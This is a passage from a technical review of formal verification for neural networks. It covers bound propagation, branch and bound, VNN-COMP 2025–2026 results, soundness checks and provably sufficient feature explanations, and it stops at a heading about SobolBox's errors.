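ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The right-hand side is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range. For the two units that depend on x2, it gives

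ReLU(x2) ≤ 0.9·x2 + 0.045

ReLU(−x2) ≤ −0.1·x2 + 0.045

Subtracting both lines from 0.5 gives f ≥ 0.41 − 0.8·x2. This bound is lowest at x2 = 0.45, where it equals 0.05, so the label is positive throughout the range. Here 0.05 is also the true minimum of f, but CROWN's bounds are generally looser.

CROWN also bounds each ReLU from below by a line λz, where λ is any slope between 0 and 1. A common rule sets λ to 1 if the range of z extends further above zero than below, and to 0 otherwise. Suppose we fix x1 at 1.03 and want to prove that the label is negative for the same range of x2. The rule gives f ≤ −0.03 − x2, which reaches 0.02 at x2 = −0.05, so the proof fails. If both slopes are 0 instead, f ≤ −0.03 and the proof succeeds. The refinement α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

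### Branch and bound

Interval bounds, CROWN and α-CROWN are all sound but incomplete. Branch and bound makes them complete by splitting the problem into cases and calculating new bounds for each one. Splitting on the sign of x2 is enough to rescue the interval method in the first example:

- **x2 between 0 and 0.45:** ReLU(−x2) is 0, so f ≥ 1 − 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05.
- **x2 between −0.05 and 0:** ReLU(x2) is 0, so f ≥ 1 − 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45.

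Both bounds are above 0, and the two cases cover the whole range, so the label never changes. If one case had remained undecided, the verifier would have split it again.

A verifier can split a problem into cases by dividing the range of a feature or by fixing a unit as on or off. Splitting features works well for networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu's five. It is impractical for images, because halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values would create 2^3,072 boxes. Verifiers for image networks therefore usually split on units. Once every unit that could switch is fixed, the network is linear and the answer is certain, but this can require exponentially many cases.

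Current tools are fast mostly because they close cases early and many at a time. The leading one, α,β-CROWN, includes the on and off conditions in its bound calculations, so it doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for each case and can process thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor. Another tool, NeuralSAT, records combinations of unit states it has found to be impossible and skips every later case that contains one.

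The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the weights represent the function. Relusplitter, a program that generates competition problems, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but more of its units can switch between active and inactive within the box. This makes the proof harder without moving the boundary, so an auditor can't predict how long verification will take from the shape of the boundary alone.

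### What the competition measures

VNN-COMP compares verifiers under common rules. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 the tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost, and the teams chose their settings before the organisers published the final test problems. On each benchmark, or set of related problems, the best tool receives 100 points and the others receive proportionally fewer. A benchmark with a thousand problems therefore counts no more than one with twelve. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample must produce it.

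Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 16 benchmarks in its main track. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. The table shows the leading tools' total scores.

| Tool | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,567 | 2,344 |
| Vibecheck | not entered | 2,279 |
| PyRAT | 1,228 | 1,814 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 1,726 |
| NNV | 796 | 1,150 |
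| CORA | 987 | 1,056 |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. The runner-up in 2026 was new. Two people at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties for wrong answers.

Many problems don't need a sophisticated verifier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple, which first searches for a counterexample and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it solved 149 of 150.

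### How large the networks are

The next table combines the sizes that Kaulen and colleagues list with the 2026 results of α,β-CROWN.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
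| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGG16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change. Another benchmark has image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The vision transformers are the smallest image networks in the table, yet the tool solved the lowest share of their problems.

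When ACAS Xu's designers first published the problems, individual proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

The solved shares for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet understate what the tools can do with ordinary images, because the benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can already handle. A more complete test used six image classifiers that their developer trained specifically to be easy to verify. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN reached an answer for 95% of 60,000 test images. However, this kind of training lowers accuracy. One of the CIFAR-10 networks, designed to withstand changes of up to 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel value, classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly. For 35% of the images, the tool could also prove that no permitted change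 would alter the correct label.

Most proofs cover only a small region of inputs. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Proofs that cover every possible input exist mainly for small control networks. In one benchmark, tools check whether a safety condition holds throughout the state space of a simulated system. The networks have two to six inputs and up to 4,000 parameters, and the top tools solved all 12 problems.

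One benchmark uses traffic-sign classifiers that replace ReLU with a function that returns only −1 or 1. No tool proved that the property held in any of the benchmark's 45 problems. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them and left the other nine undecided.

### Vision transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are difficult to analyze because they use attention. An attention layer multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input, then applies softmax, a smooth function that turns scores into weights. The network is therefore not piecewise linear, so SplineCam cannot handle it, and a verifier needs separate bounds for the multiplication and the softmax.

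The α,β-CROWN team designed the two transformers in the competition to be small enough to verify. One has two layers and divides a CIFAR-10 image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Each layer has three attention heads (parallel attention calculations). The models classify only 60% and 62% of images correctly, respectively. The team also replaced the usual layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which becomes a fixed linear function once training ends. The statements to be verified allow each pixel value to change by at most one of 255 brightness levels.

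In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 statements, Vibecheck 111 and PyRAT 70. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200. Those results may be correct, but the competition cannot confirm them. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all images for which an attack could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

### Spreading a proof over several processors

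Verification also takes much more memory than running the network. The fastest tools keep the weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split this data between two processors by adapting two techniques used to train large models.

The first technique splits both the weights and the coefficients. On a network with one very wide layer, it reduced the peak memory on each processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But it has to fall back on interval bounds for some inner layers, which caused the error of 792 mentioned earlier.

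The second technique divides only the weights among processors and briefly reassembles each layer's weights when the calculation needs them. Its bounds were bit-for-bit identical to those from a single processor, and it lowered peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. It also completed a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks. Each additional processor would save less memory than the one before, because every processor still has to hold a full layer of weights and all the coefficients.

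During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN take up most of the memory, and neither technique was designed to divide them. Even a perfect division would increase the feasible size only in proportion to the number of processors and wouldn't reduce the number of cases.

### What replaces proof for language models

The 8-billion-parameter language model mentioned earlier has over 100,000 times as many parameters as the competition's transformers. No tool in the competition verifies a network of that size. The available alternatives either prove something about a smaller part of the system or give results that are not certain.

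The sentence classifiers in the competition are an example of the first approach. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units uses 30 numbers per sentence to decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The benchmark uses generated variants of each sentence, with typing errors, changed words or paraphrasing. The task is to check whether the small network correctly labels every point in the smallest box containing all the variants.

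α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both proved 418 of these statements and found counterexamples to the other 662. A counterexample in this benchmark is a list of numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. Conversely, a proof doesn't cover a new paraphrase whose numbers fall outside the box. The proof concerns only the small network, which could serve as a filter in front of a larger system.

The second approach is statistical. NNV and its successor n2v include a method based on conformal prediction, which runs the network on sampled inputs and calculates a range that contains the output with a stated probability. NNV's developers say this method scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Like the sampling methods described earlier, it supports an average-case claim. Randomized smoothing is another option, but its guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier.

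### Replaying counterexamples

Verifiers can have bugs. A user can confirm a reported counterexample with one query to the network, but normally has to trust the verifier when it reports a proof.

Even a single query can give different results on different machines, because computers round numbers and the result can depend on the order of the steps. The point (0.7, 0.3) lies exactly on the diamond's boundary, so its score should be 0 and its label negative. In standard double-precision arithmetic, 1 − 0.7 − 0.3 gives about 0.00000000000000006, which makes the label positive. Subtracting 0.3 first gives exactly 0.

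In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a statement on one machine but not on another. They therefore published two sets of results, one counting only exact violations and one allowing a tolerance of one in a million. With the tolerance, more counterexamples counted as valid, so more of the proofs they contradicted counted as wrong. CORA's errors rose from 2 to 20 and NNV's from 0 to 19, and NNV fell behind nnenum in the ranking.

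A tolerance can penalise a tool for a correct proof. In the diamond, a proof that the score stays above 0 is consistent with an input whose score is 0.0000005, but a tolerance of 0.000001 would treat that input as a counterexample. Since a rule change in 2026, the organisers run the network on each reported input with a fixed version of the software, and the input must lie exactly within the permitted region. If the output violates the statement without any tolerance, tools that claimed a proof lose points. If it violates the statement only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool that found the input and the tools that claimed a proof can all earn full marks, even though their answers contradict each other.

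### Problems with known answers

The competition can penalise a false proof only if it has a counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false proof earns points. Some benchmarks therefore use problems whose answers are known in advance. For example, the 3-SAT networks have 50 problems with a counterexample and 50 without.

SoundnessBench hides counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them. In 2025, every problem had a counterexample, so any claimed proof almost certainly came from a bug. The 2026 version had 60 problems, and five tools each proved 14 of them. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the others and received a penalty on the last one. Vibecheck found 39, PyRAT found 7 and CORA found none. CORA left those problems undecided, and an auditor who took its failure to find counterexamples as evidence of safety would have been wrong dozens of times.

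In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN gave 3,164 correct answers and received one penalty. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers, and nnenum received 58. Tools were also penalized for counterexamples that were missing or failed the replay, so these figures overstate the number of false proofs. Agate, a new tool with 955 penalties, had a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

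Some tools share code, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tools. SuperSimple, for example, computes its bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN. Tools can also misread the statement they are meant to verify. The competition's original file format had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and the tools accepted slightly different versions. A format introduced in 2026 has a formal definition and shared software for reading it.

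Another check compares a verifier's bounds with ordinary queries. If a verifier reports that the diamond's score never falls below 0.05 on the range above, a single query in that range with a score of 0.04 would expose a bug. ACT includes this kind of test. It can catch bounds that are badly wrong but, like other sampling methods, can miss errors that affect only a few inputs.

### Proof certificates

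A better solution is for the verifier to write out its proof as a certificate that a simpler program can check, without anyone having to trust the verifier. For the first CROWN example, the certificate could consist of the two straight lines above ReLU(x2) and ReLU(−x2). Because the graph of a ReLU bends upwards, the checker only needs to confirm that each line is on or above the graph at both ends of the range. It then adds the lines and evaluates the sum at x2 = 0.45.

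With branch and bound, the certificate needs a similar list for every case and evidence that the cases cover the whole region, so it can become very long. Elboher and colleagues study how to produce such proofs when the verifier works on a simplified version of the network. The competition doesn't yet require certificates, but the organisers named them as a long-term goal in both 2025 and 2026.

Most proofs concern an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, so a certificate doesn't remove the rounding problem. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds allow for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. For other tools, the margin of the proof helps indicate whether rounding could invalidate it. If a score provably stays above 0.05 in the diamond, the margin is far larger than any rounding error, but a proof with a margin of 10^−16 might not hold on the machine that runs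 the network.

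## Explanations that come with a proof

A sufficient subset is a set of features whose values in the input guarantee its label, however the other features vary within stated limits. It shows a rejected loan applicant which parts of the application settled the decision, which a proof that every point in a box has the same label does not. Many papers call it an abductive explanation. It resembles an Anchors rule, except that a verifier has proved that it has no exceptions.

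The limits are usually given as a radius, the maximum distance each free feature may move from its value in the input. In the diamond network, f = 1 − |x1| − |x2|, the input (0.5, 0.2) has a score of 0.3. With a radius of 0.25, varying either x1 or x2 alone can lower the score only to 0.05, but varying both can lower it to −0.2, which changes the label. Fixing either feature is therefore sufficient to guarantee the label within this radius.

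### Minimal and minimum subsets

The set of all features is always sufficient, but it explains nothing. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines two stricter standards. A sufficient subset is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. It is minimum if no sufficient subset has fewer features.

In the diamond, {x1} and {x2} are each both minimal and minimum. With a third feature, a subset can be minimal without being minimum. For example, the score 1 − |x1| − 0.4|x2| − 0.4|x3| is again 0.3 at the input (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). With a radius of 0.25, freeing x1 can lower the score by 0.25, and freeing x2 or x3 can lower it by 0.1 each. The subset {x2, x3} is minimal because freeing x1 together with either x2 or x3 could lower the score by 0.35, which would make it negative. But {x2, x3} is not minimum, because {x1} is also sufficient: freeing x2 and x3 together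 lowers the score by at most 0.2.

### The deletion algorithm

The standard way to find a minimal subset is to start with every feature fixed and try to free them one at a time:

1. Choose an order for the features.
2. Free the next feature, along with those already free, and ask the verifier whether the label stays constant.
3. If the verifier proves that it does, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it permanently.
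4. Stop when every feature has had one test.

This takes one verifier call per feature. A second pass is unnecessary because the set of freed features never shrinks, so a counterexample showing that a feature can't be freed still holds at the end.

If a call to the verifier times out, the algorithm keeps the feature fixed. The explanation is still sufficient, but it may contain features that the algorithm would have freed with a faster verifier.

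The order in which the algorithm tests features determines which subset it returns. On the diamond, testing x1 first frees x1 and returns {x2}, while testing x2 first returns {x1}. In the three-feature example, starting with x1 returns the two-feature subset and starting with x2 returns {x1}. Two applicants with identical records could therefore receive correct explanations that have no feature in common. A feature missing from a sufficient subset may still affect the network's output.

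### VeriX and VeriX+

The algorithm needs 784 verifier calls for a 784-pixel image. VeriX, a tool that Wu, Wu and Barrett published in 2023, applies the algorithm to image classifiers. It blacks out or inverts each pixel and measures how much the network's confidence changes. It then tests the least influential pixels first, because freeing many pixels early tends to leave a smaller subset.

Its successor, VeriX+, is designed to find smaller subsets in less time (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations*). To choose the order, it lets each pixel vary alone within the radius and calculates a lower bound on the predicted label's score. Pixels with the highest bounds go first. Like the explanation, this ranking depends on the radius, whereas blacking out a pixel may change its value by far more than the radius allows.

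VeriX+ also tests features in batches. It tries to free half of them with one call to the verifier, and if the proof fails, it splits that half and tries again. This returns the same subset as testing them one at a time in the same order. The search takes two calls if every feature can be freed, but at least one and a half times as many calls as there are features if none can. Batching therefore saves time only when the explanation is fairly small.

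Each verifier call has to rule out every label except the predicted one. As a final improvement, VeriX+ starts with the labels that have the highest predicted probabilities, because the call ends as soon as one label cannot be ruled out.

The table shows average results for images that are not already robust at the chosen radius. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic-sign photographs.

| Network | VeriX: pixels | VeriX: seconds | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds |
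|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 187 | 92 | 180 | 28 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 106 | 439 | 101 | 42 |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 529 | 615 | 334 | 150 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 569 | 1,898 | 356 | 251 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 589 | 438 | 466 | 239 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 665 | 1,617 | 554 | 371 |

The new order makes the subsets smaller, and batching accounts for most of the time saved. The networks are tiny. The fully connected ones for MNIST and GTSRB have two hidden layers of 10 units each.

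Wu and colleagues also adapted QuickXplain, an older algorithm that changes the order as it runs. It removed on average less than one pixel more than batching did, and took 7% to 33% longer.

Wu and colleagues also applied VeriX+ to two transformers. One estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera on its wing, and its average explanation shrank from 150 pixels to 91. The other predicts whether a film review is positive. Its explanations averaged 15 tokens and took 37 seconds, although they left out reviews whose explanations had 50 tokens or more.

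### Proving sufficiency on a smaller network

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) speed up each call to the verifier by replacing the network with a smaller one. They merge groups of neurons so that the small network returns ranges guaranteed to contain the original's outputs. A subset of input features that is sufficient for the small network is therefore sufficient for the original too.

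A proof can fail on the merged network even when the property holds for the full one, because merging widens the ranges. If the proof fails, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again, and in the worst case it returns to the full network. This abstraction and refinement can save a lot of time per call, but the number of calls still grows with the number of features.

### FaVeX and reused branches

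Consecutive calls to the verifier in the deletion algorithm are nearly identical, since each adds only one feature to the free set. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, a method that uses this similarity. When the verifier splits a problem into cases by fixing units as on or off, FaVeX saves the final list of cases and starts the next call from it.

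FaVeX treats the search for counterexamples in the same way. It starts from the point where the previous search ended, which came close to changing the label, and varies only the newly freed feature. It also stops testing features in batches once a single feature has failed, because long runs of free features are unlikely after that.

The following results are averages over 100 images for fully connected networks with 100 hidden units. All three methods use the same verifier and order, so they return subsets of the same size.

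| Dataset | Pixels in the subset | One at a time | Batches | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 83 | 243 s | 146 s | 48 s |
| GTSRB | 287 | 688 s | 477 s | 30 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 204 | 468 s | 198 s | 14 s |

On GTSRB, reusing branches cut the time from 477 to 275 seconds, and the faster counterexample search cut it to 55 seconds. On much larger networks, reusing branches did not help, probably because splits useful in one call were rarely useful in the next.

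### Invariant, counterfactual and unknown features

The largest network that De Palma and colleagues tested has about 230,000 ReLU units and 17 million parameters, and its developers trained it to be easy to verify. With a limit of 60 seconds per call, the standard algorithm fixed an average of 452 of the 784 pixels across three MNIST images. It never found a counterexample and included every one of those pixels in the explanation because the verifier had run out of time, so the result depends as much on the verifier as on the network.

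De Palma and colleagues sort features into three groups. A feature is invariant if the verifier proves that freeing it cannot change the label, counterfactual if the verifier finds a label change, and unknown if the verifier times out. Unknown features stay free in later tests, which enlarges the region and makes label changes easier to find.

On the same three images, this version fixed 457 pixels, of which 207 were counterfactual and 249 unknown. It took 74 minutes per image instead of four hours. For CIFAR-10, the time per image fell from about seven hours to 1.8 hours, and 467 of 733 pixels were counterfactual.

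Fixing both the counterfactual and the unknown features guarantees the label, but fixing only the counterfactual ones doesn't. The explanation may not need every counterfactual feature, because the label change may depend on unknown features that were also free. De Palma and colleagues give an example with a small network trained on nine measurements of breast tumours. The standard algorithm proved that the eighth feature was safe to free, but the new version, which had left an unknown feature free, classed it as counterfactual.

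### FAME and freeing features in batches

All these methods depend on testing features in a good order, but choosing that order requires some idea of which features matter, which is what the explanation is supposed to reveal. FAME avoids choosing an order in advance. It can't simply test each feature alone and free all those that pass, because in the diamond example both features pass alone but fail when freed together.

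Instead, FAME uses the linear bounds that a verifier such as CROWN calculates. For the diamond, with both features free within a radius of 0.25, the bound is

f ≥ 0.91 − x1 − 0.8·x2

At the input (0.5, 0.2), the right-hand side is 0.25, which limits the total amount that freed features can use up. Freeing x1 can use up 0.25, and freeing x2 can use up 0.2. Freeing x2 alone leaves 0.05, so it is safe, which proves that the subset {x1} is sufficient without a separate call for each feature. Because these amounts add up, the same bound can show that hundreds of features are safe to free together.

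With more than two labels, each rival label has its own budget. Finding the largest set of features that fits every budget is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so FAME repeatedly picks the feature that uses the smallest share of its tightest budget. In a single round, an exact solver freed at most about nine more features on average than this method and took 9 to 13 times as long.

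The bound is too conservative to prove that freeing x1 alone is safe, because that would use the whole budget and leave a lower bound of exactly 0. But if only x1 may vary, the bound becomes f ≥ 0.8 − x1, which never falls below 0.05, and the proof succeeds. FAME uses this by limiting how many features may change at once. After freeing one batch, it recalculates the bounds for the narrower region and looks for another batch to free.

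Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on their own machine, so these times and sizes are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
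| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

The last column shows how far FAME's subsets are from minimal. Running VeriX+ on them removed 8.6 features on average for the convolutional MNIST network and fewer than one for the others. Nobody computed how far they are from the smallest possible subsets, which can be smaller than minimal ones. For three of the four networks, FAME's subsets were smaller than the minimal ones that VeriX+ found alone, even though FAME doesn't guarantee that its subsets are minimal.

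FAME also ran on a residual network for CIFAR-10, on which VeriX+ timed out or ran out of memory. One round freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeated rounds freed 476 but took 32 minutes per image. The main obstacle is that the bounds computed for deep networks are loose. Boumazouza and colleagues expect tighter bounds, such as those from α-CROWN, to free more pixels.

### Explanations as formulas

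A sufficient subset covers very few other inputs. If {x1} explains the decision at (0.5, 0.2), the proof applies only to inputs with x1 exactly equal to 0.5, which form a line segment in the plane. It doesn't cover an applicant with x1 = 0.501. Allowing each feature a range gives a box, but the box's sides are parallel to the axes, so they can't follow a sloping boundary.

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, produce regions of any shape that flat surfaces can enclose. Their method uses Craig interpolation, a technique from logic. It starts with two statements that can't both be true:

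- **A:** The input is (0.5, 0.2).
- **B:** The network gives the input a negative label.

A solver proves the contradiction. From that proof, the method extracts a third statement, the interpolant, which follows from A, contradicts B and mentions only the input features. Because it contradicts B, every input that satisfies it has the positive label. One possible interpolant for the diamond is

x1 ≥ 0, x2 ≥ 0 and x1 + x2 < 1

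This is a triangle that fills a quarter of the diamond and reaches one edge of the boundary. It also relates the features to each other, allowing a high x1 if x2 is low. A formula can follow bends in the boundary by combining several such pieces.

The method needs only one solver call, whatever the number of features. On a network that predicts heart-attack risk from 13 features, it took 0.04 seconds per patient and loosened the limits on every feature. Finding a minimal sufficient subset took 13 calls and 0.08 seconds, and freed 38% of the features.

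Different interpolation algorithms extract different formulas from the same proof. The most conservative algorithm returned little more than the original input. The others returned formulas with the following average numbers of inequalities.

| Network | Hidden units | Three middle algorithms | Most general algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 50 | 51 | 198 |
| Obesity | 40 | 46 | 64 |
| MNIST | 200 | 209 | 67,331 |

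Labbaf and colleagues concede that the formulas are too complicated to read. Removing every redundant inequality cut the heart-attack formulas from 51 inequalities to between 4 and 6, but took 8 to 17 seconds. The same step timed out on the other two networks. They suggest fixing all but two features and plotting the region for those two. For one patient, such a plot linked high risk to increasing age and falling blood pressure. The plot does not show what happens when the other 11 features change.

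### Fixing neurons to reach deeper networks

Interpolation scales well with the number of inputs but poorly with the number of layers, because the solver has to consider both states of every ReLU unit. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of cases by using the units' states at the input being explained.

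The method can either fix a unit's state or guide it. A fixed unit must keep its original state, and the method adds that condition to the explanation to keep the explanation correct. A guided unit may take either state, but the solver tries the original one first. Guiding affects only the search, so the explanation needs no extra condition.

At (0.5, 0.2) in the diamond, the units for x1 and x2 are on and the other two are off. Fixing all four leaves the solver with the linear function 1 − x1 − x2 and adds the conditions that x1 and x2 are positive. The explanation is the same triangle as before, without its edges on the axes. In general, fixing every unit confines the explanation to one linear region. A hybrid version looks for a nearby input with a different label and fixes every unit except those whose state differs between the two inputs.

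Kolárik and colleagues tested networks with up to 14 hidden layers of 50 units, with time limits of 10 to 15 minutes per image. The direct method timed out on every network with more than a few layers. Fixing all units was fastest on GTSRB and on the medical data but timed out on some deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the hybrid version did better. VeriX was much slower on images but slightly faster on the heart-attack data. They compared against VeriX because they couldn't get the newer VeriX+ to run on these networks.

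On heart-attack networks with one to four layers, every explanation found by guiding lay inside the one found by fixing units, even though one would expect fixing to shrink the explanations. The interpolation algorithm apparently generalises more from its proof when it has fewer cases to handle.

One of these formulas can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, while an explanation from VeriX takes up a few kilobytes. If each hidden unit contributes one inequality over 3,072 inputs, a network with 14 layers of 50 units needs 700 inequalities and about two million coefficients. No one can read a formula that long, but a program can analyze it. For example, it takes a few seconds to calculate how far the pixels of a digit can be darkened without leaving the proved region.

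### How hard the problem is

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked how hard it is to decide whether a sufficient subset of at most k features exists. They assumed that every feature is binary and free to take either value. The problem can be solved in polynomial time for a linear classifier, but for ReLU networks it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that most researchers believe to be harder than NP.

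The extra difficulty comes from combining two searches, one to find a subset of features and one to check that no values of the remaining features change the label. Even if a verifier could do the second search instantly, there would still be exponentially many subsets to try. The deletion algorithm avoids the first search by settling for a minimal subset, so it needs only one verifier call per feature, but each call is still NP-hard in the worst case.

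*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) compares explanations of a network's output on one input with explanations of its behaviour over a whole distribution. It allows explanations to have exceptions, and scores a subset of features by the probability that the label stays the same when the other features are redrawn at random. For a single input, fixing one more feature can lower that probability. In the diamond, with inputs uniform on the square from −1 to 1, the input (0.9, 0.05) is positive. The probability is 50% with nothing fixed, 10% with x1 fixed at 0.9, and 100% with both features fixed, so a search that adds one feature at a time could easily go wrong here.

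The probability, averaged over all inputs, never falls when another feature is fixed. In the diamond, it rises from 50% to 67% and then to 100%. Bassan and colleagues use this kind of regularity to prove that polynomial-time algorithms can find global explanations with guarantees, while even simplified versions of the problem remain NP-hard for local explanations. A loan applicant wants a local explanation, so the result for global ones doesn't help them directly.

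Some networks are easier to explain because of their design. In a neural additive model, each feature passes through its own small network, and the score is the sum of the results. The most that freeing a feature can lower the score therefore doesn't depend on the other features. The diamond is such a model, and so is the three-feature example, where the largest possible drops are 0.25, 0.1 and 0.1. An algorithm can find a minimum subset by freeing the features in order, smallest drop first, until the next one would bring the total drop above the score. In the three-feature example, this frees x2 and x3 and returns {x1}.

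*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* turns this into an algorithm. The algorithm first bounds how much freeing each feature can change the output, which is quick because each small network has only one input. It then sorts the features by this bound and uses binary search to find how many can be freed. The number of verifier calls therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, to about ten calls for 784 features. However, an additive model can't represent interactions, such as a label that is positive when exactly one of two features is on.

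### Objections to proved explanations

Many sufficient subsets are too large to be useful. VeriX+ fixed an average of 554 pixels for the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, more than half of the image, and De Palma and colleagues call one of their own standard explanations too large to be meaningful. A large subset may mean that no short reason exists, that the pixels were checked in a poor order or that the verifier timed out, and readers can't tell which from the number of pixels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree on whether size is the right measure of quality.

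A program can still use the size of an explanation to detect inputs that a network should not label. Wu and colleagues gave a digit classifier photographs from CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. A randomly chosen photograph had a larger explanation than a randomly chosen digit 93% of the time for CIFAR-10 and 98% of the time for GTSRB. Explanation size separated photographs from digits better than the network's confidence did.

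The explanation also depends on the chosen radius. At (0.5, 0.2) in the diamond, any radius below 0.15 makes the empty set sufficient, so no feature seems to matter. From 0.15 up to 0.3, one feature is enough, and from 0.3 both are necessary. A lender could make a decision look as if it depended on almost nothing by choosing a small radius. The MNIST studies described here use radii from 0.05 to 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1, so their explanation sizes are not comparable. An honest report would give the subset at several radii, or at least justify the radius it uses.

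Another difficulty is that free features vary independently, which produces inputs that never occur. Suppose x1 + x2 is always 0.7 for real applicants. Every real applicant within a radius of 0.25 of (0.5, 0.2) then has a score of at least 0.2, so no feature needs to be fixed. The deletion algorithm fixes one anyway because of combinations such as (0.75, 0.45), which no applicant has. The film-review explanations have a similar weakness, since the proof covers lists of numbers that may not correspond to any word.

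Including unrealistic inputs in the region makes explanations longer but not false, because a proof about every input in the region also covers the realistic ones. If the relationship between features is known, the verifier can take it as an extra condition, which may shorten the explanation. Realistic changes that fall outside the region, such as rotating a traffic sign, are a more serious problem because the proof doesn't cover them.

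Finally, the usual definition treats all label changes as equally serious. A pixel stays in the explanation of a 30 mph sign whether changing it could produce a 20 mph sign or a 100 mph one. For numerical outputs, such as the taxiing aircraft's estimated position, the definition used by Wu and colleagues ignores changes below a chosen tolerance. Labels could be treated similarly. VeriX+ already checks each rival label separately, so a user who cares only about dangerous mistakes could skip labels that would be harmless mistakes. This would shorten the calls and could remove more pixels from the explanation.

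## Sampled and proved answers compared on the same models

Proving an explanation can take minutes or hours for a network that Anchors could explain with a few thousand queries. Whether the proof is worth that time depends partly on how often the sampled answer is wrong. Researchers can measure that error rate by running both kinds of method on the same models and questions.

### How SobolBox decides that a statement holds

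The annual verification competition allows such a comparison because one entrant, SobolBox, never reads the weights. Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar entered it in 2025 and 2026. It works in four steps:

1. Read the limits on each input from the statement to be checked.
2. Spread points through that region using a Sobol sequence, which leaves fewer gaps than random points do, and query the network at each one.
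3. Start from the points with the highest and lowest outputs, and move uphill or downhill until the output stops improving.
4. Treat the extremes found as the network's full range of outputs, and ask a solver whether anything in that range would violate the statement.

SobolBox reports that the statement holds if the range contains no violation. The range is too narrow whenever the search misses an extreme, so Das calls these answers high-confidence but unsound. *BoxRL-NNV* (2025) presents a similar design that chooses its points by Latin hypercube sampling and refines only the most promising region.

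For example, the search can fail on the diamond network, f = 1 − |x1| − |x2|, when x1 lies between −0.5 and 0.6 and x2 lies between 0 and 0.45. A downhill search that starts where x1 is positive ends at (0.6, 0.45), where the score is −0.05 and the label is negative. One that starts where x1 is negative ends at (−0.5, 0.45), where the score is 0.05. If every search starts where x1 is negative, the tool wrongly reports that the label is always positive. A few more starting points would fix this example, but a box with 30 features has about a billion corners.

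### SobolBox's errors in 2025

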